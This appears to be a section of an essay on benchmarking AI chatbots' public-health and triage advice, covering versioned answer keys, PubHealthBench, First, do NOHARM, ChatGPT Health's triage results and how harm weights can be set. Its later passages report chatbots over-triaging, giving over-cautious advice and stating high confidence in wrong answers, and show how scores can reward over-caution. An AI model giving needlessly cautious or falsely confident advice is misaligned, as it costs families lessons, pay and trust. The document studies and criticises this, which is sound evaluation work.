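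Grading against medical evidence or professional consensus would give users some protection in such a case. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, describes a small test of this kind, in which a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania checked whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support scepticism about vaccines. This approach suits questions on which the evidence is strong, such as whether the measles vaccine works.

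It is less suitable for exact ages and intervals, which also depend on costs, health services and how people weigh benefits against harms. Expert bodies in Britain and America can draw on the same breast-screening trials, yet they recommend starting ages ten years apart. Techdirt makes a similar point about the Danish vaccine schedule, citing a Danish official who said Denmark has universal free healthcare and fewer serious outcomes from some of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. A schedule that is sound in Denmark could therefore be unsound in the United States.

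Evidence can also be too weak to set a deadline, as with the 72-hour limit for measles vaccination after exposure. A grader that relied only on evidence might reject that limit and have nothing to replace it with. Professional consensus could supply a deadline, but someone would have to choose which professionals to follow when they disagree, as American medical organizations do about mammograms.

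For most questions, the choice of guidance makes no difference. There is no serious dispute in England about the 48-hour school rule or the 12 weeks of scabies surveillance. It therefore makes sense to use the national agency's guidance by default and mark questions where a court, another official body or a major professional organisation disagrees.

### What to store with each question

A benchmark can handle most changes and national differences if it stores more than one answer with each question. For the second dose against measles, the record might look like this:

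| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country and organisation | United Kingdom, UKHSA |
| Passage | Green Book schedule chapter, version of 30 March 2026 |
| In force | From 1 January 2026 |
| Applies to | Children born on or after 1 July 2024 |
| Reference answer | 18 months |
| Previous answer | 3 years 4 months, still correct for children born before 1 July 2024 |
| Answer elsewhere | United States: 4 to 6 years |
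| Next check | When the passage changes, or after six months |

With this record, a grader can distinguish an outdated answer from one that follows another country's rule. The first error requires newer information, but a model that gives a British parent the American age may instead need to ask where the family lives.

The question should also state the country and date, for example "in England, as of 5 December 2026". Researchers could then repeat the question without those details to see whether the model works out which rule applies, asks the user for the details, or defaults to US guidance.

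The benchmark should also keep old passages. The government's page *Routine childhood immunisation schedule* (2026) links to archived copies of the schedules from before January 2026. Researchers can use these to check whether an old result was right at the time, or to grade the same answers against both the old and current schedules.

Some questions can have a fixed expiry date. For example, the MMRV catch-up programme runs from 1 November 2026 to 31 March 2028, so a question about who is eligible should expire when the programme ends. Most guidance has no end date, so a script could regularly compare the stored passage with the live page and suspend the question if the wording changes. An expert would then decide whether the answer had also changed.

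Updating the answer key makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a model scores 74% one year and its successor scores 78% the next, part of the difference may come from the new key. Researchers should therefore also report a score on the questions whose answers have stayed the same.

### Several references and two scores

When organisations disagree, a question can have several accepted references, but an answer should match one of them in full. "Start at 40 and have a mammogram every three years" combines the American starting age with the English interval, a schedule that neither country recommends. A grader that checked each part separately against any accepted source would pass it.

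The answer also has to name the right source. "The AAP recommends a yearly flu vaccine for young children" can be correct regardless of CDC's schedule at the time, whereas "CDC recommends it" might not be. When the organisations disagree, the best answer would probably tell the parent so and include what each one recommends.

Even with several references, a single score can't show whether a model departed from official guidance, gave medically bad advice, or did both. Separate scores for agreement with guidance and for medical quality would show this. The table shows how the two scores might apply to answers for a woman of 40 in England.

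| | Medically sound | Not medically sound |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with national guidance | "The NHS will first invite you between 50 and 53." | An answer that accurately repeats an official error |
| Departs from national guidance | "Have a mammogram every two years from now on." | "You will never need a mammogram." |

If answers are scored only on agreement with the guidance, both answers in the top row pass, including the one that repeats the official error. Scoring only medical soundness passes both answers in the left-hand column, although one of them recommends tests that the NHS programme does not offer at her age. Averaging the two scores would also hide the difference, because a model that repeated official errors could get the same result as one that gave good advice from another country.

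The score for medical soundness would need a panel of experts, who should see the evidence before they see the agency's recommendation. It would be less reliable than the score for agreement with the guidance. Feldman and colleagues' two experts often disagreed even with the guidance in front of them, and experts would probably disagree more without an official text. Researchers should therefore publish the score alongside a measure of how closely the experts agreed, and label an answer "unsettled" rather than "sound" or "unsound" if the panel is divided on it.

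## Which errors do the most harm to public health?

PubHealthBench counts every failed answer equally. o1 lost one mark for adding a 12-month wait before the MenACWY vaccine and one mark for ending scabies surveillance six weeks early. An answer that gave the right school rule but added "and plenty to drink" could also lose a mark if none of the grader's passages mentioned drinking. The vaccine error could leave a teenager unprotected for months, and the scabies error could restart an outbreak in a care home, but the advice to drink would probably help the child. A pass rate of 74% doesn't show which kinds of error caused the other 26% of answers to fail.

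### How a wrong date turns into harm

The length of a delay is a poor guide to the harm it does. o1's advice could delay MenACWY by up to a year, but meningococcal disease is rare, so most people who waited would come to no harm. In the measles example, the parent of a seven-month-old asked on day 4 about an antibody injection that UKHSA allows until day 6. Waiting one more day would probably do little harm, but after three days it would be too late for the injection. A grader should therefore record whether the advice missed a deadline as well as how late it was.

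When a restriction ends too early, the harm falls mostly on other people. A child who goes back to school 24 hours after a stomach bug may feel fine but could infect classmates. Under o1's scabies advice, staff could stop checking residents before some who were already infested started itching. The mites could then spread before anybody noticed, and the home might have to treat everyone again.

The harm from an early vaccine dose depends on whether the dose counts. A measles vaccine given before the first birthday doesn't count towards the routine schedule, partly because antibodies from the mother can weaken a young baby's response. The child then needs another injection, and if the clinic doesn't notice, the family may wrongly believe for years that the child is protected. But a second measles dose given seven months ahead of the British schedule still counts, so "too early" covers both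 a serious error and a fairly minor one.

Needless screening can lead to overdiagnosis, finding a disease that would never have troubled the person. Doctors usually can't tell which cases these are, so they treat them, and the patient has the side effects without any benefit. False alarms also do harm. If 10,000 healthy 45-year-olds took a bowel test because a chatbot told them to, and 2% tested positive, 200 people would need further investigation and would compete with people who have symptoms for colonoscopy appointments.

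Needless treatment can harm people who never used the chatbot. Each unnecessary course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria a chance to multiply and spread, and a later patient may need a drug that no longer works. Needless treatment can also use up scarce supplies. If a chatbot recommends the antibody injection for a baby who needs only the measles vaccine, someone at higher risk could go without the injection during a shortage.

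### The same mistake, thousands of times

A chatbot that gets the school rule wrong can mislead many more families than a doctor who misremembers it. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026).

If one in 10,000 of those people asked how long a child with diarrhoea should stay off school, that would be 4,000 families a day. If the chatbot had learned the right rule but got one answer in 20 wrong, it would mislead 200 of them, but if it had learned the wrong rule, it would mislead all 4,000. On the free-text version of PubHealthBench, which has 760 questions, the wrong rule would lower its score by about 0.13 percentage points.

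A repeated error can also affect many people in one place at the same time. During a norovirus outbreak, many parents at one school may ask the same question in the same week. If they are all told that a child can go back after 24 hours, several infectious children could return on the same day. But repeated errors are easier to find than occasional ones, and a developer who learns of one can correct it for everyone at once.

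A rough estimate of the harm from one error therefore multiplies four things:

$$\text{harm} = \text{people who ask} \times \text{share misled} \times \text{share who act on it} \times \text{harm per case}$$

The harm per case has to include harm to classmates, other residents and future patients. A benchmark measures only the share of people misled, often from a single answer to each question. A rare question about a measles contact could matter more or less than a common one about head lice, depending on the other three numbers.

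### What physicians counted as severe harm

Medical researchers have gone further than public-health researchers in rating harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists. The fourth version of the paper uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, with details changed to protect patients. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the specialist's advice.

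The team asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions on every case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Judgment | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Appropriate | Leaving the action out | Severe at 9, moderate at 8, mild at 7 |
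| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending the action | Mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it dropped to the tier below. The ratings were fairly consistent. For 84% of the actions, all three physicians gave the same rating or only one differed, by a single point.

The team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The best system gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were wrong actions. By comparison, a plan that recommended nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

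These rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the model's plan and did nothing else. The team's model grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, which tends to raise the rates. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up. Requiring all three physicians to agree has the opposite effect, because it moves some serious errors into a lower tier. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

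A doctor who reads the plan won't necessarily add what it leaves out. In a randomised study in the same paper, 101 physicians each worked on six cases. They wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

### ChatGPT Health and the cases at either end

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it judged urgency. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

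The study used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 texts had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians set the correct level using clinical guidelines, and for half of the texts they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

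The table shows the other half, which had a single correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

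ChatGPT Health did worst on the mildest and the most urgent cases. Advice to see a doctor in a day or two is too late for an emergency and unnecessary for someone who could safely stay at home. Rating a case too low puts the patient at risk, while rating it too high adds to the pressure on local services (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*).

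The figure of 51.6% comes from only two emergencies: an asthma attack that had not fully responded to an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that advised too little urgency. The team later tried four emergencies with more obvious signs, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look very ill, so the figure does not mean that it misses half of all emergencies.

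The chatbot's stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors. It averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for case difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly found that chatbots reported high confidence on all 23 emergencies they rated too low.

### Does a forced choice measure the advice?

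A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that real users don't make a chatbot choose among four lettered answers. The prompt also told ChatGPT Health to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. The reviewer suggested that the chatbot might hedge or give different advice in an open conversation, and that physicians could then grade what it wrote.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they chose the fixed format deliberately, so they could compare responses without interpreting prose. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations but did not run an open-ended version. They also argued that real users would give messier information than the test did, so the error rates were likely a lower bound. According to Pulse Today, a British publication for GPs, an OpenAI spokesperson also objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

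Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the reviewer's suggestion. They gave the same 60 texts, without the variations in race and other details, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so their results are not direct evidence about it. The table shows how often the six models rated the urgency of the four emergency texts too low.

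| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The scores probably overstate how much more dangerous free text is. All the free-text answers that counted as too low were one level below an emergency, and most told the patient to get medical help the same day. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders put "today" in the lower one. In the ketoacidosis case without blood tests, for example, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a small sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

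The format can also distort results in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care every time in free text, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test. Across all 60 texts, the models did slightly worse in free text (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%).

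The reviewer was therefore right that the format matters, although it didn't consistently make the models look better or worse. The paper's argument about a lower bound remains unproven. A grader for public-health advice can avoid part of the problem by storing the time given in the answer instead of a category, since "today" is easy to compare with a deadline but hard to fit into a category that starts tomorrow. The grader would still need a way to record conditional advice, which made up 60% of the free-text answers.

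### What carries over to public-health guidance

The percentages from these studies don't apply to PubHealthBench. *First, do NOHARM* asked for a complete plan for a difficult patient, which gives a model dozens of chances to leave something out. The answer to a question about the school rule contains perhaps three or four facts. Omissions may well be a smaller share of the serious errors in PubHealthBench, even though Harris and colleagues also found that they were one of the main problems.

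The harm ratings are even less suited to public-health guidance. *First, do NOHARM* told its physicians to rate only medical harm to the patient. By that standard, sending a child back to school after 24 hours does almost no harm, because the child has recovered. Ending scabies surveillance early would also look mild if the panel considered only the residents who had already completed treatment. A panel for public-health guidance would need to rate each error separately for the person who follows the advice and for everyone else.

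The clinical benchmark also gives less weight to timing. A model that recommends the right drug for the wrong number of days gets half credit. That may be reasonable for many prescriptions, but under the same rule an incorrect answer of "heightened surveillance for four weeks" would earn half the marks even though the question was only about how long surveillance should last.

The order of work is worth copying. Physicians rated the harm of each action before anybody graded a model, so the grader only had to decide which actions an answer contained. On this task, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively). Models seem much less reliable when they rate harm or quality themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, with a Krippendorff's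 alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.04.

### Two models with the same pass rate

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of weighting. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions and pass 150, so both score 75%. A tends to give advice that is too early, while B more often delays protection and recommends more than people need. The table gives their errors and two sets of weights. One set gives the most weight to the spread of infection, and the other to lost protection.

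| Error | Model A | Model B | Spread-first weight | Protection-first weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or surveillance ended too early | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Protection left out or given after its deadline | 4 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Needless test, treatment or time at home | 6 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless extra advice | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All failed answers | 50 | 50 | | |

To get the harm score, multiply each count by its weight and add the results. A lower score is better.

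| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-first weights | 100 + 20 + 12 = 132 | 20 + 60 + 32 = 112 | B |
| Protection-first weights | 50 + 40 + 12 = 102 | 10 + 120 + 32 = 162 | A |

Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. A care home might prefer the weights that put spread first during an outbreak, and a clinic that advises pregnant women exposed to measles might prefer the other set.

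It is more useful to publish the point at which the ranking changes. Let *e* be the weight for ending a restriction too early, *p* the weight for lost protection and *n* the weight for needless measures. The difference between the two scores is then:

$$A - B = 8e - 8p - 10n$$

A does worse than B only if *e*, the weight for ending a restriction early, is greater than *p* + 1.25*n*, where *p* is the weight for lost protection. If *n* is 2, *e* must be more than 2.5 points higher than *p*. Readers can decide whether they believe the difference is that large without accepting anyone's exact weights.

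These weights are too crude for real use because they treat all errors within a row alike. Missing the deadline for a measles injection can have far worse consequences than missing one for a routine booster. A real benchmark would need a weight for each question, as in *First, do NOHARM*, and an estimate of how many people ask it.

### The trouble with rewarding caution

Delays and omissions can lead to deaths, so heavy penalties for them seem sensible. However, a model can avoid most of these errors by recommending everything at once, and it will score well if the penalty for excess advice is small.

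If a score penalizes ratings that are too low heavily enough, a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department can beat ChatGPT Health. In the 480 responses with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health rated 43 cases too low and 119 too high. The chatbot that always answered "go to the emergency department now" would be useless, but it would rate none too low and 416 too high. If one case rated too low counts as much as seven rated too high, ChatGPT Health gets 420 penalty points and the useless chatbot gets 416. A factor of seven isn't extreme, since *First, do NOHARM* counts a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24.

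The invented example has the same weakness. Suppose a model C also fails 50 questions, always by recommending needless tests, treatment or time at home. It would score 100, which is better than A or B under either set of weights. Raising the weight for needless measures from 2 to 3 would put C last under the spread-first weights, but C would still score better than B under the protection-first weights.

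Over-cautious public-health advice does harm. UKHSA does not require children with conjunctivitis to stay at home. If parents keep them home on a chatbot's advice, the children miss lessons and some parents lose pay. Families who find that the advice was stricter than the school's may also take the next warning less seriously, including one about measles.

A benchmark can avoid rewarding over-caution by including enough questions for which the right answer is to do nothing, such as those about conditions that don't require exclusion from school. It can also set a separate limit on over-cautious errors, so that a model can't offset them with good results elsewhere. The psychiatric triage study recorded the direction of each error by subtracting the correct urgency level from the chatbot's, so a positive number meant too much urgency and a negative number too little. Because positive and negative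 errors can cancel out in an average, the study also measured the size of each error without its sign and reported the two kinds separately.

### Who should choose the weights?

A company that sells a chatbot should not choose the weights for its own test, because it could look for a set that makes its model win. Researchers who choose the weights after seeing the results have a milder version of the same problem.

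*First, do NOHARM* used physicians' harm ratings but chose the multipliers of 1, 8 and 24 by a search. The team looked for a range where small changes to the weights barely altered the order of the models, then took the lowest weights that met its standard. This makes the ranking less dependent on arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and the weights may still reflect values that few people share.

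Doctors are well placed to judge how likely an error is to injure a patient, though even they disagree about what counts as an error. A physician who reviewed 15 contested answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues agreed with the benchmark's level of urgency on only six. Epidemiologists at an agency such as UKHSA know more about how far an infection will spread from one child who returns to school too soon. Neither group has special authority on how many lost school days are worth one prevented infection. A parent without sick pay and the parent of a child having chemotherapy are both affected by that decision and could reasonably disagree about it.

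For a national benchmark, the agency could appoint a panel that includes those parents, clinicians, and representatives of schools and care homes. The panel should set the weights before anyone tests a model and explain its reasons. The weights might reasonably change during a measles outbreak, when a missed vaccine matters more than usual, but the agency would then have to rescore earlier results before comparing them with new ones.

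Whatever the panel decides, the benchmark should publish the unweighted count of each type of error. A hospital, a school or another country could then apply its own weights. Without those counts, people outside the team can see only that models A and B both scored 75%.
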